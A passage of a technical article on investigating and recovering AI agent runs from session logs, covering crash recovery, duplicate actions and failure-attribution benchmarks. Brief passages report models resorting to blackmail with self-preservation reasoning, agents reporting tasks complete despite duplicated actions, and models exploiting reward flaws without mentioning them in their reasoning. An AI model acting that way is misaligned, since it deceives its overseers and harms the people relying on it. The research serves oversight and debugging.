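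The difficulty is that when the model chooses again at one step, it also chooses again at every later step. Mahale shows how misleading this can be with a chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. Step 2 retrieves some information, and step 4 acts on it by copying its value 90% of the time. The result is the average of steps 2 and 4. Steps 1 and 3 have no influence. In the original run, steps 2 and 4 were both 1, so the result was 1. The table shows how the average result changes when the model chooses again at one step:

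| Step | Against the original run, with new chance in later steps | Against the original run, with the same chance in later steps | Against forks that keep the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the column with new chance, step 1 looks as important as step 2 because going back to step 1 also reruns step 2. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome. In Mahale's 60 simulated runs, this rule always gave step 4, while the comparison with the same chance gave step 2 in 52 of them. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, because the result became final at step 4 but depended mostly on step 2.

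Later steps must reuse the random draws from the original run to keep chance the same, so the harness would have to record those draws. Even then, step 2 appears to have no effect in about one run in ten, because its direct influence and its influence through step 4 cancel out. Neither Shah nor Mahale reports a test on a live agent with real tools.

The last column of the table applies a measure from *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compares forks from just before a step with forks from just after it. The average result is 0.95 if step 2 stays at 1 and 0.50 if the model chooses again at step 2. Steps without influence score zero. The measure compares two groups of forks, as in the shop's case, and needs no record of the random draws. It gives a step's average effect, which may differ from the step's effect in the run under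 investigation.

He and colleagues tried this on coding agents tasked with finding the files relevant to a bug report. They continued runs from 190 points in 38 tasks, eight times from each point, for a total of 1,901 continuations in 12.7 hours. Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were statistically significant at the usual threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

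The conditions were better than in most real investigations, because repeated tool calls returned the same results and no run included a compaction. The weak point was the small number of continuations. With eight forks in each group, a yes-or-no outcome near 50% has a margin of error of about 49 percentage points. He and colleagues used a finer measure, the share of the correct files that the agent found, but half of the segments they examined still showed no variation. They conclude that single steps may well matter, but that their effects are too small to measure at a realistic cost.

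### Resampling the reasoning and randomizing live runs

Forks can also start in the middle of the model's reasoning, which can help explain why an agent acted as it did. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. The reasoning in these runs can include sentences about self-preservation, which a reader of the log might take for the motive. But when Macar and colleagues generated the rest of the text many times from selected points, these sentences had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

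They also found that inserting edited text into the reasoning had small and unstable effects. They instead sample continuations from the model repeatedly and pick one with the desired property. This matters to a developer who forks a run with a hand-written summary, since the model may react differently to text it would not have written.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses randomization instead of forks. While an agent works, the software chooses between two options at each suitable point with equal probability, for example whether to send a tool call for review or carry it out directly. After many runs, comparing the outcomes shows the average effect of a review. This method doesn't need restored files or recorded responses, but it has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and it can't explain a single past run.

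## Experiments on crashes and recovery

Rebuilding a finished run from its log changes nothing outside the log, but an agent that resumes after a crash goes on acting. Suppose the process running the online shop's agent dies just after event 9 of the ten-event example, the call that emails the owner. Event 10, "Email sent", never reaches the log. The harness may have died before contacting the mail server, the message may still be in a queue, or the owner may already have read it. The log looks the same in each case, and the process that takes over has to choose:

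| Before the crash | New process sends the email | New process doesn't send it |
|---|---|---|
| The email had not gone out | The owner gets one email | The owner gets none |
| The email had gone out | The owner gets two | The owner gets one |

The harness also has to fill the gap in the message list, as Pixir does with a synthetic result. If it writes "failed" instead of the accurate "outcome unknown", the model will probably send the email again.

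### Writing the intention first

The new process can find a record of the email only because the harness wrote event 9 before running the tool. If a harness writes a call and its result together after the tool returns, the log ends at event 8, and the agent carries on as if it had never tried to send anything. Logging the call first is safer, and database engineers call this write-ahead logging. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists 30 decisions a harness builder has to make, and one of the resulting rules is to log side effects before they run.

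*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, shows how logging an intention before acting on it helps after a crash. If the log contains no intention, the action never started. If it contains one and the runtime can certify that it had not yet contacted the outside service, the runtime can safely drop the intention. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, because neither a timeout nor a dead process is evidence that nothing happened.

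Some uncertainty always remains, because the log and the mail server are separate systems and no single operation changes both. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that records every action before it leaves the process. The paper reports that a crash between an effect and the record of its result can still leave a call that the outside service has to resolve. *ElephantAgent* (2026) lists the same limitation.

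*Atomix* (2026), a system that treats tool calls as transactions, reports a test of this gap. The test killed the prototype at four points, 50 times each. In the 100 trials where the process died before the effect, the effect never happened. In the 100 where it died afterwards, the effect happened exactly once. The test covered one process and a tool adapter backed by a SQLite database, and *Atomix* does not claim crash safety for distributed systems.

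### Idempotency keys, checks and compensation

An idempotency key is a label for one intended action. The harness writes it to the log with the intention and sends it with the request. If the server receives the same key again, it returns the original answer instead of repeating the action. With a key in event 9, the new process could send the request again whether or not the email had been sent before the crash. This works only if the mail service supports keys and the new process reuses the key from the log.

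Without a key, the harness can ask the mail server which messages it has sent. If the email is on the list, the harness can log that result and move on. If it isn't, the call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without the email being visible yet, as *RetryBench* (2026) points out.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose the harness has to get the email out within a time T if the original request was lost, so it must resend by then. Let λ be the delay before a sent message shows up on the server's list, and let δ be the time the original request takes to go through. If

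δ > T + λ

then every check before the resend gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. The harness resends, and the owner gets two emails. With T at 10 minutes and λ at 2, a queue that releases the message after 13 minutes is enough. If the mail service guaranteed a maximum delay, the harness could wait that long and then check, but few services document one.

Once an action has been duplicated, the shop can only compensate for it. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer did pay twice. If the duplicate is an email, the shop can only send a correction. Compensation requires knowing which decision caused which effects, so *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, recommends that every side effect carry a pointer to the records that justified it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any form of rollback.

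### How often agents repeat an action

Li measured these effects in 25,930 test runs with nine models. The agents worked with six simulated services, such as billing and email, and the test software lost, delayed or duplicated their requests. The agent's process stayed alive, but losing an answer leaves an agent as uncertain as a crash does. For four of the models, Li compared realistic tools, few of which accept keys, with tools that all accept them:

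| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate, few tools accept keys | Runs with a duplicate, all tools accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its answer got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service acted only after the agent had given up waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When only the response was lost, six frontier models almost never repeated the action (0.5% of runs), because they checked before retrying. Checking didn't help when the request was still in transit. Agents used keys when they could, and the remaining late duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or created a new key for the retry. Li suggests that the harness assign one key per action and override any other key.

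A lookup that misses recent actions can do more harm than having none. The frontier models duplicated about 30% of non-repeatable actions when they could look up the result and 13% when they could not. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported the task as completed, so its closing message is weak evidence that it acted only once. The log may also miss duplicates, because some client software retries failed requests automatically, without involving the model. When Li turned on automatic retries, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A log that contains only what the model saw will show one call and one result even if a retry sent the customer a second email.

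### How Logos records and recovers a session

Logos, which Jia and colleagues built to meet their four conditions, runs each tool and each session in its own process. The processes exchange messages through a router, which keeps a table of the available tools but no session content.

The session log is an append-only text file with one JSON object per line, and no process owns it. Logos writes each step to the file before announcing it to the other processes. The model receives long tool results in shortened form, while the file keeps the full text. When Logos rebuilds a session, it checks four things:

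| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| I1 | Every entry lies between the start and end markers of one turn |
| I2 | The entries' identifiers always increase |
| I3 | Every tool call has exactly one result with the same identifier |
| I4 | The rebuilt message list equals the one the session showed |

These checks can reveal a damaged log but may miss edits. If someone deletes a tool call and its result, the remaining identifiers still increase and every remaining call still has a result. I4 would reveal the deletion only if the original message list survives elsewhere.

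After a crash, recovery follows the same path as normal work:

1. A new process takes over the dead process's identifier, reads the log and rebuilds the message list.
2. It sends the model an input built from the list and writes the reply to the log as it arrives.
3. If the reply requests a tool, the router forwards the call, and the process appends the result to the log.
4. The process announces the change and returns to step 2.

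The new process repeats any call whose result is not in the log. If Logos followed only this rule, it would send the shop's email again. Jia and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to tools whose calls are safe to repeat, either by nature or because they use keys. They leave emails and payments to Shi and colleagues' two remedies, which are to hold the action back or compensate for it.

### One killed tool process in each of 200 tasks

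The main experiment used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. Each task is a scripted conversation in which the agent has to bring a small simulated system into the right final state. At the first tool call of the second round, the test software killed the process that ran the tools. A separate monitoring program, called a watchdog, restarted the process after 60 seconds, but all its data was gone. The kill took effect in 197 tasks.

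Jia and colleagues compared three arrangements with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the same tools:

- **Logos:** tools and sessions in separate processes, with the log in a file that none of them owns.
- **MCP:** tools in separate processes, connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. A host process keeps the session.
- **DeepSeek Harness:** plugins, session and records in one process.

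| Result | Logos | MCP | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions kept, of 197 | 197 | 197 | 0 |
| Calls to a dead endpoint | 0 | 1,212 | 189 |
| Records lost | 0 | 0 | 1,293 |
| Calls repeated after recovery | 192 | 125 | 314 |
| Tasks solved without a fault | 82.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Tasks solved with the fault | 60.0% | 53.0% | 21.0% |
| Passed the benchmark's validator with the fault | 42.5% | 36.0% | 1.5% |

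The two designs differ most clearly in calls to a dead endpoint. MCP doesn't notify the host when a tool server dies, so the model kept calling the dead server. In Logos, the router broadcasts that the tool is offline and answers any further call with an error that names the missing tool. In 179 of the 197 tasks, the model then stopped calling the tool, and in the other 18 the tool came back before the next call. The agents made the 192 repeated calls in Logos to restore data that the restart had erased.

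With a second model, mimo-v2.5-pro, Logos again lost no records and made no calls to a dead endpoint. But MCP scored higher on the benchmark's validator, with 44.0% against 37.5% for Logos.

### What the 197 kills do and do not test

The "say-once" rule determines the result for DeepSeek Harness (dsh). Under this rule, the test software sends each user instruction only once, even if the agent crashes. When dsh reopens a session, the earlier instructions are gone and its tools are unavailable, so Jia and colleagues count the old session as lost and the reopened one as new. They argue that if the software could resend instructions, no arrangement would lose a session and the comparison would show no difference. In everyday use, however, a person can repeat a request after a crash.

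In 178 of the tasks, the process running the session was still alive after 60 seconds but had no way to reconnect its tools, so the zero doesn't mean that dsh crashed 197 times. Jia and colleagues define a lost record as one lost with the conversation, so it may still be on the disk. Atlas Cloud's tests showed that dsh does write its session logs to files.

The experiment also provides little evidence about recovery from a log. In Logos and MCP, it killed only the tools. The session ran in a different process, so it kept running, as expected, and didn't have to be rebuilt. The result does support keeping tools in separate processes and reporting their failures.

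Jia and colleagues built Logos themselves, and each task ran only once per arrangement and model. Logos's 7-point lead over MCP in solved tasks has a 95% interval of about −3 to 17 points, using the earlier formula for groups of forks, so it may be due to chance. Its 39-point lead over dsh is far too large to be due to chance. The tools acted only inside a test world that the restart wiped clean, so a repeated call could do no harm. Logos doesn't force its log entries to disk, so a power cut could erase entries that would survive a process crash.

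### Holding calls until the tool returns

Jia and colleagues also tried an addition that works outside MCP. A program intercepts a call that fails because the connection is down, hides the failure from the model, and sends the call again once the tool is back. They applied the same policy to Logos:

| With calls held back | Logos | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Passed the benchmark's validator | 66.0% | 69.5% |
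| Calls repeated after recovery | 186 | 212 |

Both arrangements improved considerably, and MCP now did as well as the other. Developers who already use MCP can apparently get most of the practical benefit without rebuilding their harness. But for tools that act on the world, this policy is the kind of automatic retry that caused many duplicates in Li's tests. It also hides the outage from the model, so an overseer could learn of it only if the harness logs the held calls separately.

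### Killing the session itself

A smaller experiment comes much closer to the shop's problem. Jia and colleagues killed the session process at four points during a tool call, in 20 sessions each. All 80 sessions recovered and finished. The later the kill, the fewer tool rounds remained to be done again. The last column applies the recovery rule to the shop's email, assuming that Logos treated it like the test tools:

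| Moment of the kill | Tool rounds redone | The shop's email |
|---|---|---|
| While the tool was running | 4 | May have gone out; Logos sends it again |
| After the tool returned, before Logos wrote the result | 4 | Has gone out; Logos sends it again |
| After Logos wrote the result, before it announced it | 3 | Has gone out; Logos doesn't resend it |
| After the announcement | 2 | Has gone out; Logos doesn't resend it |

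The second row is the critical one. Logos recovered in all 20 of those sessions because the test tools allowed repetition.

### Longer missions and planned replacements

In the mission trial, a main agent delegated work to four others and had to deliver four numbers. Each of the eight missions ran five times in each arrangement, for a total of 120 runs, all with mimo-v2.5-pro. The test software injected the same 17 faults into each arrangement: 3 kills, 6 delays, 3 corrupted answers and 5 silences. Every mission succeeded. The arrangements performed the same under delays, corrupted answers and silences, because the model received an error and tried again.

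All three kills ended the main session in dsh, which had to start the missions over. Logos and MCP kept their sessions, though MCP made 28 calls to dead processes. Logos was still the slowest, with a median of 322 seconds for the three missions with a kill, compared with 220 for dsh and 114 for MCP. Three kills are too few for firm conclusions about speed. The missions only read data, so they didn't test whether an interrupted write would be repeated.

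To test planned changes, Jia and colleagues added, removed or replaced a tool partway through an eight-task conversation. All 45 changes, 15 in each arrangement, succeeded without restarting the host. Replacement took a median of 1 millisecond in dsh, 60 in Logos and 2,132 in MCP, so dsh was fastest when nothing crashed. After a removal, the model never called the missing tool in Logos, but called it once per conversation in MCP and once or twice in dsh.

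This is an easy case for the software because the changed tool kept no data between calls and its replacement returned exactly the same output. For an investigator, it is as hard as the case of the shop's two email tool versions, because the results don't reveal the change. Logos broadcasts such changes, and the stored stream of all events could help, but it is large, with 509,506 events for the main experiment.

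### LogAct

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Meta that treats an uncertain action the opposite way. The system can keep its log on remote storage, so the log survives if the machine running the agent is lost. Several components share the log. One writes the model's intention, others approve or reject it, and an executor carries out what they approve and writes the result. At most one intention is under way at a time, so a crash can leave only one in doubt.

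A restarted executor doesn't retry that intention. It logs the restart, and the model then proposes how to inspect the situation and what to redo or undo. These proposals go through the same approval as any other action. In the shop's case, LogAct wouldn't automatically send a second email, so the owner might get none until the model has investigated. If the model checks the sent folder while the email is still in a queue, it can make the same mistake as the agents in Li's tests.

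A process that seems dead may only have lost its connection, so starting a replacement could leave two processes acting for the same agent. In LogAct, the replacement adds a log entry that puts it in charge, and every component ignores any intention the old process adds after that entry. In Logos, the router refuses a second live connection under the same identifier. When 100 processes tried to register one identifier at the same moment, exactly one succeeded. Neither measure stops a request that the old process has already sent, so LogAct also has to cut a replaced executor off from outside services or use services that tolerate repeated requests.

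LogAct's evidence for recovery is one demonstration. An agent had to compute checksums for 2,000 folders and used a method that was very slow on a network drive. Balakrishnan and colleagues stopped it after 1,184 folders and started a second agent with instructions to read the first one's intentions, avoid repeating work and fix any obvious cause of the slowness. The second agent counted 1,184 lines in the output file. It then found the slow command, replaced it and processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

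The second agent learned from the log what the first had been trying to do, but it had to use the output file to see how far the first had got. In LogAct, an intention can be a whole program with thousands of effects, and the log has only one entry for it until the program ends. Computing a checksum twice is also harmless. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee recovery will leave the system in a clean state, because a model directs it.

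### Crash tests by other groups

*Nexus* (2026), a report by the developer Nexilume Research on its own platform, directly measured the duplicate entries that agents added after a worker process died. Agents without a journal of completed operations added six per task. Agents with the journal added none, but took 0.933 seconds longer per task in normal operation. The journal prevents agents from repeating actions whose results it contains. Nexilume also tested a crash that happened after an action had taken effect in an outside system but before it was recorded, and concluded that the receiving system then has to recognise duplicates itself.

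*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) mainly tested whether advice helps an agent recover from faults. It used a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and injected the faults between the agents and the platform. Compared with a neutral reminder to continue, advice changed the success rates of three models by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points. The 8.3-point drop was with GPT-4o mini, which in 20 cases failed with the advice but succeeded with the neutral reminder. In all 20, the agent with advice hit a rate limit, a temporary cap on requests, and gave up without calling another tool. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked.

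Information from the harness's records seems to help more. In a later experiment, Gupta gave agents details of completed operations that had reached the harness but not the agent, along with advice on the next step. With GPT-4o mini, the number of correct final states rose from 72 to 82 out of 96. In five of the ten additional successes, GitLab had carried out a change but the agent never saw the response. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the information from that of the advice. Such a record also exists only if the response reaches the harness before the harness crashes.

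Operators can run a simple version of these tests on their own agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends stopping the process after several steps, without deleting anything, and checking whether a replacement can tell from the stored files alone which work is complete, which is pending and which outside effects are uncertain. For each interrupted action, the replacement should return the recorded result, produce the same final state, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. An agent that stops at event 9 and asks the shop's owner whether the email arrived would pass.

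## Tests of whether a log reveals what went wrong and why

Even when a log is complete and unaltered, someone still has to read it to find what went wrong, and a failed run can take hundreds of steps. To build failure-attribution benchmarks, researchers collect logs of failed runs and have people mark the step that caused each failure. They then ask a language model to name that step. In 2025, the best method found the exact step in about one run in seven. The best 2026 result is about one in two on the same logs, but about one in four on much longer logs.

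### Who&When and TRAIL

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require looking things up and combining the results.

A run may contain several mistakes, so the benchmark needs a rule for choosing one. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The decisive error is the earliest pair (i, t) for which

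Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

Three experts marked the first mistake in each run whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took each expert 23 to 31 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the error by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the error. GPT-4o was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log (53.5% correct), and best at finding the exact step when it read step by step (14.2%). On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it found almost none of the exact steps with any of these methods.

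These scores somewhat understate the methods' practical value. On logs from the one hand-built system, the method that reads the whole log came within five steps of the error in 43% of cases, which would save a person a lot of reading. All three methods also identified which of that system's agents caused the most failures overall.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model has to find every error in a monitoring trace and classify it, for example as a wrong choice of tool or a misread result. The benchmark has 148 traces with 841 marked errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a combined score of 18% on web research traces and 5% on programming traces. The programming traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them.

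### Results in 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an exact-step score of 52.7% on all 184 Who&When logs. Newer models account for part of the improvement. The best of the three 2025 methods scored 37.5% when run with current models. The rest comes from the paper's own method, which traces how information passes from step to step.

Even without a special method, current models also do much better than the methods of 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several by asking them directly. Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 50.8% of the shorter logs and 35.7% of the longer ones, compared with at most 25.5% and 8.8% for the 2025 methods. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on the longer ones (39.3%)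 by getting just one more log right.

DeFA has the highest score so far, finding the exact step in 80.3% of 300 logs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators produced the failures by inserting errors into runs. Inserted errors seem to be much easier to spot, so the score is less impressive than it looks. When the same model simply read the whole log, it found 69.7% of them, but only 17.9% of the errors in the original Who&When. *BLADE* (2026) also reports removing metadata from Who&When Pro's files that revealed where the errors had been inserted.

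*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with 1,140 failures that arose in ordinary runs. The tasks include programming, travel planning and using websites. The logs average 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the decisive error. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step of the decisive error in 13.2% of the logs, and the paper's new method found it in 24.1%. On a subset of 200 logs, stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 raised the new method's score to 30–32%.

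| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | Average steps per run | Best exact-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 methods | 184 | 22 | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 184 | 22 | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 300 | 7.5 in the full benchmark | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | 24.1% |

Length is probably not the only reason for the low score in the last row, because the tasks and the agents differ too.

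People also find the long logs hard. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared 310 pairs of labels, each from two annotators who had read the same log. The two chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts later settled the disagreements. A model that contradicts the final label may therefore have picked a step that a careful person would also choose, and a score near 100% is not a realistic goal.

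### Which step counts as the cause

Some disagreement over which step is at fault comes from how fault is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the TraceElephant benchmark, in which the step at fault is the one where failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, that agent is at fault, because the run could still have been saved until then.

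In the online shop's ten-event log, the compaction summary in event 8 left out the warning about negative prices, and so did the email to the owner. Suppose a second agent had to compare every email with the test results before it went out, and it approved this one. The decisive error would be the summary under Who&When's rule and the approval under TraceElephant's. The shop might want to fix both, but an investigator who reports one of them as the cause should say which rule they used.

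### What the log has to contain

TraceElephant also shows how much a reader's success depends on what the framework recorded. The benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems, and its logs include the full input that each agent received. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the logs and measured how often a model that could search them still found the exact step:

| What the model could use | Exact step found |
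|---|---|
| The agents' outputs | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system's setup | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and setup | 30% |
| All of these, and the ability to run parts of the system again | 33% |

Logging the inputs and the setup nearly doubled the score, while re-running the system added only three points. This is good evidence for dsh's rule that anything the model sees must be in the log. Without the inputs, a reader knows the order in which the agents wrote things but not what each agent saw. The Who&When logs lack these inputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably determine the cause of failure in at least 21% of them.

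In all these tests, the model's input also included the correct final answer to the task. Without it, the last two scores fell to 26% and 28%. Investigators often don't have this answer.

### Why long logs are hard to read

In a long run, a mistake and its visible effect may be far apart. In one LongRCA log of agents planning a trip, an agent at step 73 recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later steps copied the wrong total into the plan, and repeated checks did not catch it. During one check, an agent corrected a different mistake in the budget for food and activities, which could easily lead a reader to think the budget was now right.

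TraceElephant shows a similar effect for Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. The model found the decisive error 8% of the time when it occurred in the first third of the run, 19% when it occurred in the middle third, and 52% when it occurred in the last. The other two systems did not show this pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's frequent changes of plan delay the visible effects of early mistakes.

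A list of entries sorted by time also doesn't show which earlier results a tool call used. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that a call may use a result from many steps earlier, while two neighboring calls may be unrelated.

Suppose a customer in France asks the online shop for the price of a lamp in euros, and the agent does the following:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
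|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file rates_june.csv | $1 = €0.80 |
| 2 | Look up the price of the lamp | $100 |
| 3 | Fetch today's exchange rate | $1 = €0.90 |
| 4 | Check the stock | 100 lamps |
| 5 | Write quote.pdf, with 100 × 0.80 = €80 | File saved |
| 6 | Email quote.pdf to the customer | Email sent |

The quote should have been €90. The arguments of step 5 show that the agent didn't use today's rate, although it had fetched that rate before it wrote the quote. Anyone who skims the list will probably assume that it did use it. The error is easy to notice in a six-row table, but in a real log hundreds of entries might separate steps 1 and 5.

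A provenance graph contains the same steps but connects each result to the calls that used it:

1 → 5, 2 → 5, 5 → 6

The agent fetched the right rate in step 3 but didn't use it, so no arrow leaves that step and the investigator can go straight to step 5.

### How AgentTrails builds the graph

AgentTrails, a prototype from New York University, builds such graphs from logs that don't contain the connections. This sets it apart from ActiveGraph, which writes a pointer to the triggering event while the agent is running. AgentTrails turns every tool call into one kind of node and every input, result or file into another. It then looks for each result in the arguments of later calls. If K(eⱼ) is the set of names that identify result eⱼ, such as a file name, a web address or an identifier, the program draws an arrow from eⱼ to a later call aᵢ when

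K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(arguments of aᵢ) ≠ ∅,  with j < i

The symbol ∩ stands for the names that both sets contain, so the condition holds when the later call mentions at least one name from the earlier call's set. In the shop's log, step 6 mentions quote.pdf, which step 5 created, so the arrow between the two steps is based on an exact match.

The exchange rate is a harder case because 0.80 is only a number. AgentTrails stores matches of this kind as candidates:

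| Possible connection | Evidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 → 6 | Same file name | Yes |
| 1 → 5 | Same number, 0.80 | Yes |
| 2 → 5 | Same number, 100 | Yes |
| 4 → 5 | Same number, 100 | No: 100 is the number of lamps in stock |

A language model then reviews the draft and proposes changes. The program accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes and preserves chronological order. It also keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so an investigator can see which arrows are partly guesswork.

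A missing arrow is weaker evidence than a correct one, because any text in the model's input can affect its next action without leaving a word or number that a program could match. For example, the agent may have sent the quote only because step 4 showed that the lamp was in stock, even though the number of lamps appears nowhere in the email.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated AgentTrails on agents doing scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to calculate the frequency of a transition in a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph showed several physical constants feeding into one intermediate value, which the agent then used to calculate two energy levels and finally the frequency. For a genetics task, they merged the graphs of three runs and found that the lower-scoring runs contained detours that the best run did not.

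These demonstrations show that the program can produce a readable graph, but not how often the graph's arrows are correct. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct connections in ten logs by hand. They call their first results promising but report no figures. They have not tested whether people find faults faster with the graph than with the list.

### Whether graphs help to find the faulty step

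The best evidence on this question comes from DeFA, which builds its own graph by having a language model connect the steps that use each other's results. The model marks suspicious steps and traces where each possible error came from and what later steps did with it. It then chooses the decisive error from these steps.

In one Who&When log, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The graph connects the steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table at step 12 was correct, so DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human annotators had.

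Deng and colleagues also removed the connections while letting the model choose from the same steps, and accuracy fell. When they gave the diagnoses to a program that writes lessons for agents from past runs, the agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program used its own analysis.

But a graph doesn't guarantee a better result. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested FALAT, another method that traces dependencies, on the long LongRCA logs. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it found only 2.8% of the exact steps, fewer than any other method, including the simple ones from 2025. With stronger models, it scored between 14% and 18% on the smaller subset. A model can make mistakes when it infers a graph, and a wrong arrow early in a long log may lead an investigator away from the error.

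### What AgentTrace adds during the run

An agent framework can make its logs easier to read by recording more of the connections between events as the agent runs. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that does this without changes to the agent's code. The package wraps the agent's functions so that each one produces an event when it starts and another when it finishes or fails.

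The package records three kinds of events. Operational events record the agent's function calls and how long they took. Cognitive events record exchanges with the model, including any reasoning text. Contextual events record calls to outside systems, such as web requests and database queries. All events from one run share an identifier and are nested, so a reader can see which function call a database query belonged to.

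For the shop's quote, AgentTrace could show that the agent contacted a bank's server during step 3 and how the server responded. It would not show that the number in step 5 came from step 1, because nesting shows only which operation ran inside another. AgentTrace also stores summaries of arguments and results, which may omit the number or file name that AgentTrails would need for a match.

If AgentTrace fails to write or send an event, the agent carries on, so the log can have gaps. This error handling suits monitoring better than investigation. dsh instead raises an error if the model's input doesn't match the log.

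AlSayyad and colleagues present a design and an implementation but no evaluation. They say the package adds little overhead but give no measurements, and they did not test whether its records help anyone find a fault.

### Whether the log contains the model's reasoning

Finding the faulty step does not fully explain a failure. On Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of runs but named the right kind of error in only 41.0%. Even a specific description of the error, such as "the agent used the old exchange rate", doesn't explain why the agent made it. For that, the most direct evidence in the log is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or call a tool.

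The model's provider decides how much of the reasoning text reaches the log. DeepSeek's models return it, so dsh can log it, whereas Codex gets only a summary and an encrypted block. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers using the Claude 4 models of 2025 also get a summary, written by a different model, and the full reasoning in encrypted form.

A summary of reasoning may omit an important detail. If the shop's agent briefly considered the new exchange rate and rejected it, a summary such as "calculated the price in euros" would leave this out. A log should therefore state whether it contains the full reasoning or a summary. AgentTrace extracts reasoning only when the model's reply contains it in a marked section, so reasoning may be missing from a log because the provider withheld it.

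### Whether the reasoning text reflects what drove the answer

Even a model's full reasoning text may not contain the real reason for its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor considers C the right answer. If a model chose C only when given the hint, the hint had very probably changed its answer. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning text 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

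They also trained models on tasks with a flaw that allowed a high score without a correct solution. The models learned to use the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

An investigator therefore can't conclude much from what the reasoning leaves out. The file with the June rates may have determined the price even if the reasoning before step 5 doesn't mention it. The investigator also needs to check stated motives, such as the sentences about self-preservation in the blackmail scenarios of Macar and colleagues.

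Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a log) contain information missing from its written answer. They had seven small open-weight models name the faulty step in Who&When logs, then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to find that step from the activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best prompt found 14.3% of the faulty steps in the shorter logs, and the probe found 47.6%.

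The comparison favors the probe, because it learned from logs with the right step marked. But the models could also make some use of the information themselves. Zheng and colleagues identified the parts of each model that focused on the faulty step and increased those parts' influence on the model's answer. Every model then found the exact step more often than with the best prompt, on both shorter and longer logs. The experiment tested answers, not reasoning text, and the models were far smaller than those behind most agents. Still, it shows that a model's output can omit information the model has computed, and a session log contains the output but not the activations.

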